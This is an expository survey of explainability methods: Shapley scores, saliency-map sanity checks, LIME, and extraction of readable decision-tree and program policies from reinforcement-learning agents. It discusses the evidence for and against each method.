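Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, but their example supports a narrower conclusion. The lamp can light only outdoors, so learning that the robot is outdoors doubles the average output, and the score for "outdoors" correctly reflects this. But the score is misleading as an explanation of what kept the lamp off this time, which is what people usually want to know when they ask about one decision.

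Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 functions that take four yes-or-no inputs and don't always give the same answer. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one for at least one decision, and this happened in about a tenth of all decisions. An irrelevant input got the highest score, as in the lamp example, in only 1.9% of the functions. These figures don't measure how often either happens in trained networks. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives similar examples for models that output numbers, including ones whose output can't change abruptly, and mentions proposed corrections to the scores.

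### What the scores cannot settle

People often use feature scores to decide what to change. For example, an engineer might want to know whether a little more charge would raise a controller's output. Suppose controllers A and B depend only on battery charge, and both output 0 at 50%. A's output rises by 0.1 for each extra percentage point. B's output rises quickly to 1.5 at 55%, then falls by 0.1 per point. At 60% charge, both output 1. With 50% as the baseline, completeness means that battery charge has a score of 1 − 0 = 1 for both controllers, even though a little more charge would raise A's output and lower B's.

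*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear here if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and must decide which of two ways the output responds to one input, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the output rises, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance when it falls. For any rule, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Flipping a coin gives ½ for both, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

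The first main assumption is that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about, such as 50% when the user cares about 55% to 65%. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and very differently further away, as moderately sized ReLU networks are. Bilodeau and colleagues could therefore construct a network with any combination of score and behaviour near the input, much like controllers A and B.

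This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, the plain gradient and LIME, which fits a simple model around one example, did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but those tests concerned single pixels, and people normally look at whole regions of a map.

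The theorem doesn't cover every case. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and most methods work for linear models. Rerunning the network on changed inputs also works, but it may take many runs. For a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of a certain size over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the network's output can't change too steeply.

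More recent evidence also suggests that scores are worse at showing the direction of an effect than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder with the effects of changing those features inside the model. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another), but their correlations with the direction were not statistically significant. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

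Feature scores also cannot always rank inputs reliably when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose a robot measures both the percentage and the voltage of its battery. One training run might produce a network that relies on the percentage, and the next an equally accurate network that relies on the voltage. If the ranking of the two inputs stays the same across both runs, it is wrong about at least one of the networks. A method can be both faithful to each network and stable across runs only if it leaves the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it decides between every pair of inputs. The theorem does not rule out a faithful ranking for one particular network.

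### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A saliency map should change if the network changes enough. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. They included several variants of the gradient. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, which makes cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two.

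| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the map changed |
| Grad-CAM | the map changed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | the signs were scrambled, but the outline of the object remained |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | almost no change |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit was now unrelated to its label. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a network.

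Integrated gradients maps show outlines from the input image because the method multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is the image itself. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this multiplication carries the structure of the input into the map. They also found that the results for images do not apply directly to text.

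Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the test can mislead. If an image contains only a digit, a map that highlights the digit may be right for both the trained network and the random one. They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer was known and would differ between the networks. In one, each image showed a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. In another, each image showed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps from guided backpropagation now highlighted the correct object and differed clearly from those for an untrained network.

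Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, pure noise passes the test easily, because two unrelated noisy maps look nothing like each other. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map should show this both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also covered image regions with blurred patches, in the order each map ranked them, and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. Guided backpropagation did much better here than the gradient or integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the randomisation test. The paper also cites evidence that integrated gradients pass the randomisation test if one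 keeps the signs of the scores.

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a map, especially since small changes to a method can be enough to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) got existing methods to pass by using the gradients for all the labels instead of only the chosen one. Researchers still use the test to rule out maps that only trace edges. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM maps focused sharply on the signer's hand but became almost uniform when the researchers randomised the last layers. The maps seem to depend on what the network learned, but each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate the fingers.

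### Blurring the screen of a game agent

For agents that play Atari video games, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced maps based on blurring. The method blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the agent's network again, and measures how much its outputs change:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original screen and A is a blurred copy. The mask M is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. π is the list of scores the network gives the possible actions before converting the scores into probabilities. If the scores for up, down and stay are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1.4 and 0, the patch's saliency is ½ × (1² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.58. Repeating this for patches across the screen produces the map.

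A high saliency score means that the patch affects the network's outputs, but it doesn't show which action the patch favours. The patch may not affect the choice of action at all. If blurring it lowered all three action scores by 1, its saliency score would be 1.5, but the action probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the action scores. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw action scores because they gave sharper maps.

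One of their agents beat the built-in opponent at Pong, a simple table-tennis game, more than 95% of the time. It seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. But in the maps, almost nothing except the agent's own paddle mattered before the winning shot, and even the ball hardly did. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was entirely predictable. This is plausible, but the maps don't establish it, because the method blurs only the current frame and the agent had a memory, so it could have been tracking the ball from earlier frames.

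In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers to see how often researchers check such interpretations. Eleven of the papers made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this type by changing the game itself, which avoids the unnatural images that blurring creates. In Breakout, players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall for the ball. The tunnel is often bright in saliency maps, which suggests that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when it moves. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter on the right and dimmer on the left. Moving the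 ball and paddle with the bricks did not restore the pattern. The agent may have learned something about tunnels in one place, but not a general habit of aiming at them.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was almost always bright on the maps, suggesting that the agent used it to find its way. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and ran 50 games for each change. The changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, so the display affected its play. But the brightness of the score followed almost the same course as in normal games. The correlations between the changes in brightness and in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were insignificant. Someone looking only at the maps could not have told which changes would hurt the agent.

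Atrey and colleagues also tested the impression that enemies became brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player, which had suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, they found almost no correlation between distance and brightness (between −0.06 and 0.04).

Part of the difficulty is that a feature can matter to an agent in several ways. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates a feature's effects on behaviour (which action the agent takes), outcome (how much reward it collects) and prediction (how much reward it expects). For example, the battery reading might strongly affect the delivery robot's estimate of future reward but not its decision to keep driving. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out that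 explaining such an estimate doesn't explain how features shape the agent's behaviour or its results. The CoinRun study has the same limitation, because it scored objects by their effect on the network's value estimate.

### Measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers would like a number for how faithful a map is, instead of checking claims one by one. The usual approach is to remove parts of the input and measure how far the output falls. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the highlighted parts are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those parts are kept. A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

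These two measures can conflict even for a tiny model. One example is the robot that adds 4 points for a full battery, 3 for a nearby customer and 1 for a dry road, and drives on if the total is at least 3.5. If all three conditions hold and an explanation highlights only the battery, the explanation is sufficient, because the battery's 4 points are enough on their own. But if we remove only the battery, the other two conditions also add up to 4 and the robot still drives on, so the explanation seems to have missed something. The conflict arises because the decision has more than one sufficient reason, not because either measure is faulty.

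*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses such conflicts, including those with a third measure, infidelity, which compares the scores with how the output changes when someone alters the input. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, adds that the result of a removal test can depend on the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the test measures the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. The network's confidence may also fall because a scan with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in its training data, not because the hole covers something important. Without knowing how the test was set up, a reader can't learn much from a report that one map is "more faithful" than another.

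### Finding suspicious cues

Saliency maps have been most useful for finding cues that a network should not be using. In a well-known case, a network seemed to recognise what was in a photograph, but a saliency map showed that it was relying on a label printed at the bottom. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. Even an imprecise map is valuable in such cases, because someone can test the finding by covering the label and running the network again.

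Greydanus and colleagues tested how well their maps reveal such cues. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely move. For a control group, those pixels were random. All the agents played at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps revealed the difference in all three games tested. Because the researchers had planted the cue, they knew what a correct map should show, so this is stronger evidence than their interpretation of the Pong agent.

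Their maps also helped to diagnose a failure. An agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly did not seem to track the ghosts it was supposed to avoid. This led Greydanus and colleagues to look at the rewards, where they found an explanation that the map didn't contain. The agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

A saliency map that highlights no suspicious cues is much less informative than one that does. Integrated gradients can give an input a score of zero even when the output depends on it, and blurring a patch of the screen may have little effect because the same information appears elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

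Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) turn this advice into a procedure in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average the result over a fixed set of 50 inputs. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in the averages must come from the network's weights and not from an object's size or colour. They compare agents trained with different algorithms or rewards, repeat the main results with other saliency methods, and test whether the differences in saliency correspond to differences in the agents' behaviour.

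With this procedure, Beylier and colleagues found agents that had learned unintended strategies because of their rewards, and simulated human users that relied too heavily on redundant senses. But they don't treat the averages as proof that a policy uses an object. In Breakout, for example, they also changed the colours of the bricks and other parts of the screen to see how well each agent performed.

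## Can a simpler stand-in model explain a network?

Feature scores show which inputs affected an output, but not how the network combined them. A surrogate model, trained to imitate the network, can show a whole procedure, such as a short series of tests. Engineers use surrogates to explain a single decision or the network's overall behaviour, or to replace the network. Only a replacement explains the acting system exactly, because the readable model then makes the decisions.

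### Explaining one decision with LIME

The best-known method for explaining single decisions is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work with any model, since it needs only the model's outputs (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). Knab, Marton and colleagues report in their survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), that more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025.

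LIME first divides the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many altered copies of the input, each with some parts removed at random, and runs the network on all of them. Finally, it fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where x is the original input, z an altered copy, z′ the list of parts that the copy retains, and f(z) the network's output for it. D is the distance between the copy and the original. The width σ sets how quickly a copy loses influence as that distance grows. The explanation consists of g's weights, usually limited to a few parts.

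Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME gave large weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the training messages that would not help it classify messages from elsewhere.

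The weights also depend on which neighbours LIME looks at and how much each one counts. Take the robot's two-neuron controller, which computes 3 − 0.1 × shortfall − excess, with 70% charge and a 1 km trip. To keep the sums short, suppose we vary only the battery and try charges of 40%, 50% and so on up to 100%. The scores are 1 and 2 for the first two and 3 for the rest, because charge above 60% makes no difference. The slope of the best straight line depends on the width:

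| Width σ | Score gained per percentage point of charge |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.004 |
| 30 points | 0.026 |
| so large that all neighbours count equally | 0.029 |

The controller's real slope is 0 above 60% and 0.1 below it. Each line in the table is the best fit for its own weighting of the neighbours, yet the last makes the battery look almost seven times as important as the first. LIME also draws its neighbours at random, so a run that drew only charges of 60% or more would give a slope of zero.

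LIME's explanations vary between runs, and *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. It adds that many of the neighbours LIME draws are so far from the input being explained that they have almost no weight, so running the network on them is wasted computation. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed mathematically how LIME works on tabular data. This version of LIME divides each input's range into four bins and records only whether a neighbour falls into the same bin as the original. If the model being explained is linear, LIME's weights are on average proportional to the model's gradient, so LIME does pick up the inputs that matter. But they also proved that a badly chosen neighbourhood width can make an important input disappear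 from the explanation. If the width is very small, only neighbours in the same bins as the original count. These neighbours all have identical records, so LIME's linear stand-in gives every input a weight of zero.

This happens with real data too. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) got only zero weights on a wine dataset with a width of 0.1, and the ranking of the inputs changed when they raised the width from the usual 0.75 to 100. But *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that an input the model never uses gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. A large weight is therefore better evidence that the model uses an input than a zero weight is that it doesn't, much as with saliency maps.

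LIME cannot explain some behaviour, whatever width is used. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain that label, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists unstable explanations and hard-to-choose settings among LIME's weaknesses.

### Copying a whole policy with VIPER

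Unlike a surrogate for one decision, which only has to be accurate near one input, a copy of a policy has to be accurate in every state the agent reaches. If the copy controls the agent, its own mistakes help determine which states those are.

Suppose engineers train a decision tree on recordings of a delivery robot whose network always recharges at 40% battery. When the tree controls the robot, it makes a small mistake and lets the battery fall to 30%. The recordings contain no examples of this situation, so the tree's next action is little better than a guess and may lead to a situation even less like the recordings. Plain imitation of an expert often fails this way, even when the copy agrees with the expert in nearly all the recorded situations.

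An older method, DAGGER, deals with the problem by letting the copy choose the actions. The expert network then labels every situation the copy reached with the action the expert would have taken. DAGGER adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new copy on all of them, and repeats the cycle. If the tree lets the battery fall to 30%, the next tree's training data will include what the expert would do at that level.

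Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a way to concentrate on costly mistakes. Their method, VIPER, draws its training examples with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

which is the expert's expected return in situation s minus the expected return after the worst possible action. Suppose that in one situation recharging is worth 0.65 and driving on 0.60. The difference is 0.05, so it hardly matters what the tree does. In another, with a nearly empty battery, recharging is worth 0.6 and driving on −0.5. The difference is 1.1, and VIPER draws this example 22 times as often. A small tree can't copy everything, so it should spend its few tests on situations like the second.

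Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example of why fidelity, or agreement with the original, is a poor target on its own. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The expert policy walks left and turns off at a junction just before the end, where it collects the highest reward. There is a slightly smaller reward at the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left has high fidelity because it differs from the expert only at the junction, but it gets no reward. One that always goes right gets nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the expert almost everywhere and so has much lower fidelity.

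In the Atari game Pong, the expert was a network that always won 21–0. VIPER's trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the image. The table shows how many nodes (tests and endpoints) the smallest tree needed to reach a given result, where 21 is a perfect score and 0 is a draw:

| Score | VIPER | DAGGER without the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
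| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

These trees were meant to make proofs possible. For a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. Both the tree and the ball's motion divide the possible situations into regions in which everything follows linear formulas, so "the paddle misses the ball" can be written as a set of inequalities that a program can try to solve. The program found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues added a test at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

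In full Pong, they calculated how far each of five situations could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds per situation. For a comparable network, a specialised verification tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. They also proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics.

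These proofs apply only to the trees. The original network for simplified Pong did not make the first tree's mistake at the edge of the screen, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they had no way of knowing whether it made others. Someone who used the first tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network made this mistake, and after the repair they would have credited the network with a guarantee that had been proved only for the tree.

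Size is also a problem. For a simulated running robot, the tree earned 96% of the network's reward but needed 9,757 nodes. A tree can't approximate some networks well, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees extracted from such networks perform poorly.

### Programs that people can edit

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for copies short enough to read. Their method, INTERPRETER, also has the expert label the situations its trees get into. But a single test in its trees can compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. An ordinary tree would need a long series of tests to do this. The method ignores quantities that never change and turns the finished tree into a short Python program of "if" and "else" lines.

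With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. They did worse than the networks in Tennis and failed to control two simulated walking robots. Kohler and colleagues also found that giving more weight to serious mistakes did not change the size of their Pong trees, contrary to VIPER's result. They suggest that the comparisons between two quantities or their different way of limiting tree size may explain the difference.

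The programs' main advantage is that people can correct them. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies. Neither the network nor the extracted program brought divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when there is a diver, and the share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. To correct the network, they would have had to change the reward and retrain it.

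In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are 99.9% correlated, so this worked until the researchers tried a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing "enemy" with "ball" in that test fixed the problem without affecting normal play.

The network may have been tracking the opponent too, since other researchers had found that many Pong agents fail against the motionless opponent. But the program can't establish this, because when two quantities are almost identical, a tree can copy the network equally well with either, whichever one the network uses. To find out, an engineer would have to run the network itself against the motionless opponent.

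The programs also need a list of the objects on the screen, which Kohler and colleagues took from the game's memory. The explanation can't include anything missing from this list. For example, a Seaquest program without access to the oxygen level could not contain a rule about surfacing for air.

### Copies made from recordings

VIPER and INTERPRETER both have to query the expert repeatedly, but sometimes only recordings of its behavior are available. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) train a linear policy on a fixed set of recordings that also contain the expert's estimate of the return for each action. The training objective favors both the expert's actions and actions with a high advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the expert's average in that situation.

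One test was a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, many of which had the same effect. A copy trained to reproduce the exact action has to learn differences that don't matter. Including the advantage gave higher and steadier rewards than imitation alone. In a second task, where small errors did little harm, imitation alone was enough.

Dispoto and colleagues also copied an agent that traded a financial asset. The agent consisted of large collections of decision trees, and the usual importance scores suggested that most of its many inputs mattered. The linear copy followed a simple rule. It bought when the volume of the best offers to buy was larger than that of the best offers to sell, and bet on a falling price when it was smaller. The rule was profitable as long as trading cost nothing. It is a clear hypothesis about the agent and more useful to a trader than a long list of scores, but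 it does not show that the agent used only these volumes.

A copy can also take the form of logical rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions of agents that fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. People first chose the vocabulary for the rules, such as what the agent is carrying and how far away the nearest shelves are. A program then searched for the shortest set of rules that accounted for the recorded actions. One rule it found is to go forward if the agent is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

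Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules produced the action the agent took. This "activation rate" rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the rules still missed most of what the agents did. The measure is also lenient, because rules that allowed every action in every situation would score 100%. The rules for picking up and putting down shelves did much better than those for moving around. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movement is harder to capture because an agent can get to the same place in several ways, for instance by turning left three times instead of right once.

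The rate for right turns was low, but a reader could not tell that from the rules alone. One rule has the agent turn right if it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is to the east. This sounds sensible, and the researchers single it out as a good rule.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogates are bound to fail as explanations. A surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate is wrong about some inputs. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and people who can't tell which ones can't trust its explanation of any case.

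Rudin's conclusion holds only for surrogates that people can understand. The exact decision trees that Seidel and Borghoff derive from neural networks are perfect surrogates, but for a large network they are far too big to read. The conclusion also applies only to complete stand-ins, not to every explanation. For example, "This model gives asthma patients a lower risk" can be exactly true of a model without being able to replace it.

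You can easily check whether the two models agree on a particular case by running both. For the delivery robot, this would show that its tree and its neuron disagree at 60% charge and 5.5 km.

But a surrogate can also give the wrong reason when its output matches the network's. At 40% charge and 4 km, both the tree and the neuron send the robot to recharge. The tree does so because the battery is below 50%, a rule that would prevent any trip at 40%. The neuron would drive 1 km on the same charge (2 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, which is above zero), so its decision to recharge depends on the combination of charge and distance. Running both models on this one case would not have revealed the difference.

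Rudin considers this the more important problem and illustrates it with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin doesn't claim to know how COMPAS computes its scores, which is secret, but argues that the surrogate can't show whether COMPAS uses race.

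This problem remains even when the two models agree perfectly on the available data. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy an expert's rule for fertilising maize, and the resulting program gave exactly the same amounts. The expert's rule follows the calendar, with doses 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing, but the program compares the nitrogen level with the number of days, the plant's weight and other quantities. In a season with unusual growth, the two could give different doses.

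The best reply to Rudin is that an approximation can be useful if people know how large its error is and where it occurs. Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted that only a complete description of a model can be completely faithful to it. They proposed measuring how well LIME's linear model fits the neighbours it was trained on and showing the result to the user.

For the delivery robot, we can calculate the error exactly. If all charges and all distances up to 10 km are equally common, the tree agrees with the neuron in 86% of cases. In 12%, the robot would recharge if it followed the tree but drive on if it followed the neuron, and in 2% the reverse is true. For trips under 3.75 km with at least 50% charge, the tree and the neuron always agree. An engineer can therefore safely use the tree to predict the neuron's decisions on those trips, but not on long ones.

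For a large network, engineers have to estimate a surrogate's error from a sample. If the surrogate agrees with the network in 1,000 randomly chosen situations, the true rate of disagreement is very probably below 0.3%, but only for situations of the same kind. That is enough to summarise typical behaviour, but not to rule out a rare and dangerous action. Engineers can also test the surrogate's reasons by using it to predict what the network will do when they change an input, and then running the network. The COMPAS dispute was hard to resolve partly because outsiders couldn't run this kind of test.

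People can also deliberately make such explanations misleading. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) notes that research on these attacks has widely used LIME.

Rudin recommends letting the readable model make the decision. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises the proposal as a rule that people should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives only after proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, would probably fail this test. Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests equally well.

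## Can a policy be learned in readable form, and what does that cost?

If the readable model will make the decisions anyway, as Rudin recommends, engineers can train a tree, a program or a set of rules directly for reward, without first training a network to copy. This also changes what a small model learns, because it no longer has to use its few tests to reproduce an expert's choices.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* uses a simulated three-lane road to compare trees trained to copy a policy with trees trained directly for reward. Two lanes have potholes, and the third has none but gives 10% less reward per unit of distance. The best driver keeps switching lanes to dodge the potholes. A shallow tree can't encode the positions of all the potholes, so a tree that VIPER trains to copy this driver hits some of them. A tree trained directly for reward can stay in the lane without potholes. In one set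 of trials, such trees earned 45.4 out of a possible 50 with about one level of tests on average, while VIPER's trees earned 46.3 with six. With nearly ten levels, another version of the direct method reached 49.2, while VIPER's trees of similar depth still earned 46.3.

### Searching for the best tree

Training a tree for reward is difficult because there are so many possible trees. With ten inputs, nine thresholds for each and four actions, there are about 187 million trees with two levels of tests and about three billion billion with three. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't help. If the delivery robot's battery threshold moves from 50% to 50.1%, no decision changes unless the charge lies between the two, so the slope of the reward is almost always zero. As with copied policies, a fixed list of recorded situations isn't enough to train on either.

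For small problems, a solver can still find the best tree. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, OMDT, that writes the task and the tree together as linear constraints in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. OMDT could handle 1,000 to 10,000 states and trees of up to about five to seven levels, but on tic-tac-toe it needed hours to do better than VIPER. SPOT works in rounds, each of which calculates the value of every state under the current tree and then finds the best tree for those values. Xiong and colleagues report that this is about ten times faster than existing approaches. The solver guarantees the best tree only within each round, so the final tree may not be the best overall.

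Neither method uses a neural network at any stage. But both need a complete list of states and the probability of every transition between them, which nobody has for a robot with a camera.

### Trees trained by gradient descent

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that works around the zero slopes. For every test in the tree, SYMPOL stores a score and a threshold for each input, and the test uses only the input with the highest score. The test subtracts that input's threshold from its value, converts the difference z into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and rounds the result to 0 or 1 to choose the branch.

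Suppose the robot's charge is 0.55 and the threshold is 0.50. The logistic function turns the difference of 0.05 into 0.51, which rounds to 1. Because of this rounding, the policy that acts is an ordinary tree throughout training. The rounding step has no useful slope, so the training program ignores it when computing the gradient and uses the slope of the logistic function, about 0.25 here, which allows the threshold to move.

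SYMPOL still needs a neural network during training to estimate the expected return in each situation. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than this estimate. Engineers can discard the network afterwards, and the tree that people read is exactly the one that chooses the actions.

The table gives average rewards on five standard control tasks (higher is better). The copied trees imitate a trained network and have up to eight levels of tests:

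| Task | SYMPOL's tree | Copied tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swing up a jointed arm | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Land a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | 241 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with about 290 for these copies, and usually did as well or better. But researchers commonly count the landing task as solved at a reward of 200, so −57 is a failure. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may not be ideal for physical relationships. Each test compares one input with a fixed number, so a rule such as "drive on if the battery is above 10 × distance + 10" takes many tests to approximate. Trees do better when the inputs are categories, a point that *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats. In a grid world where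 the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL's tree scored 0.95 and the network 0.76.

Another grid world shows how a readable policy can expose a fault. The agent must pass some lava to reach a goal in the top right corner, and both stay in place during training. SYMPOL consistently solved the task, but when Marton and colleagues read the tree, they saw that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as did networks trained on the same task. After retraining with random positions, the tree also recognised the goal, and the agent solved the changed levels. Researchers found a similar fault in the CoinRun agents only by moving the coin, whereas this one was visible in the tree before any test.

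### Turning questions into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn a decision tree by changing the task instead of the training method. The agent sees only a range for each input rather than its exact value, and it has extra actions for querying the inputs to narrow those ranges.

The delivery robot might start with a charge range of 0–100% and a distance range of 0–10 km. It first checks whether the charge is above 50%. The charge is 60%, so the range narrows to 50–100%. It then checks whether the trip is longer than 5 km. The trip is 4 km, so the range narrows to 0–5 km, and the robot drives on. Both ranges then reset for the next decision. Each check carries a small penalty, which discourages unnecessary ones.

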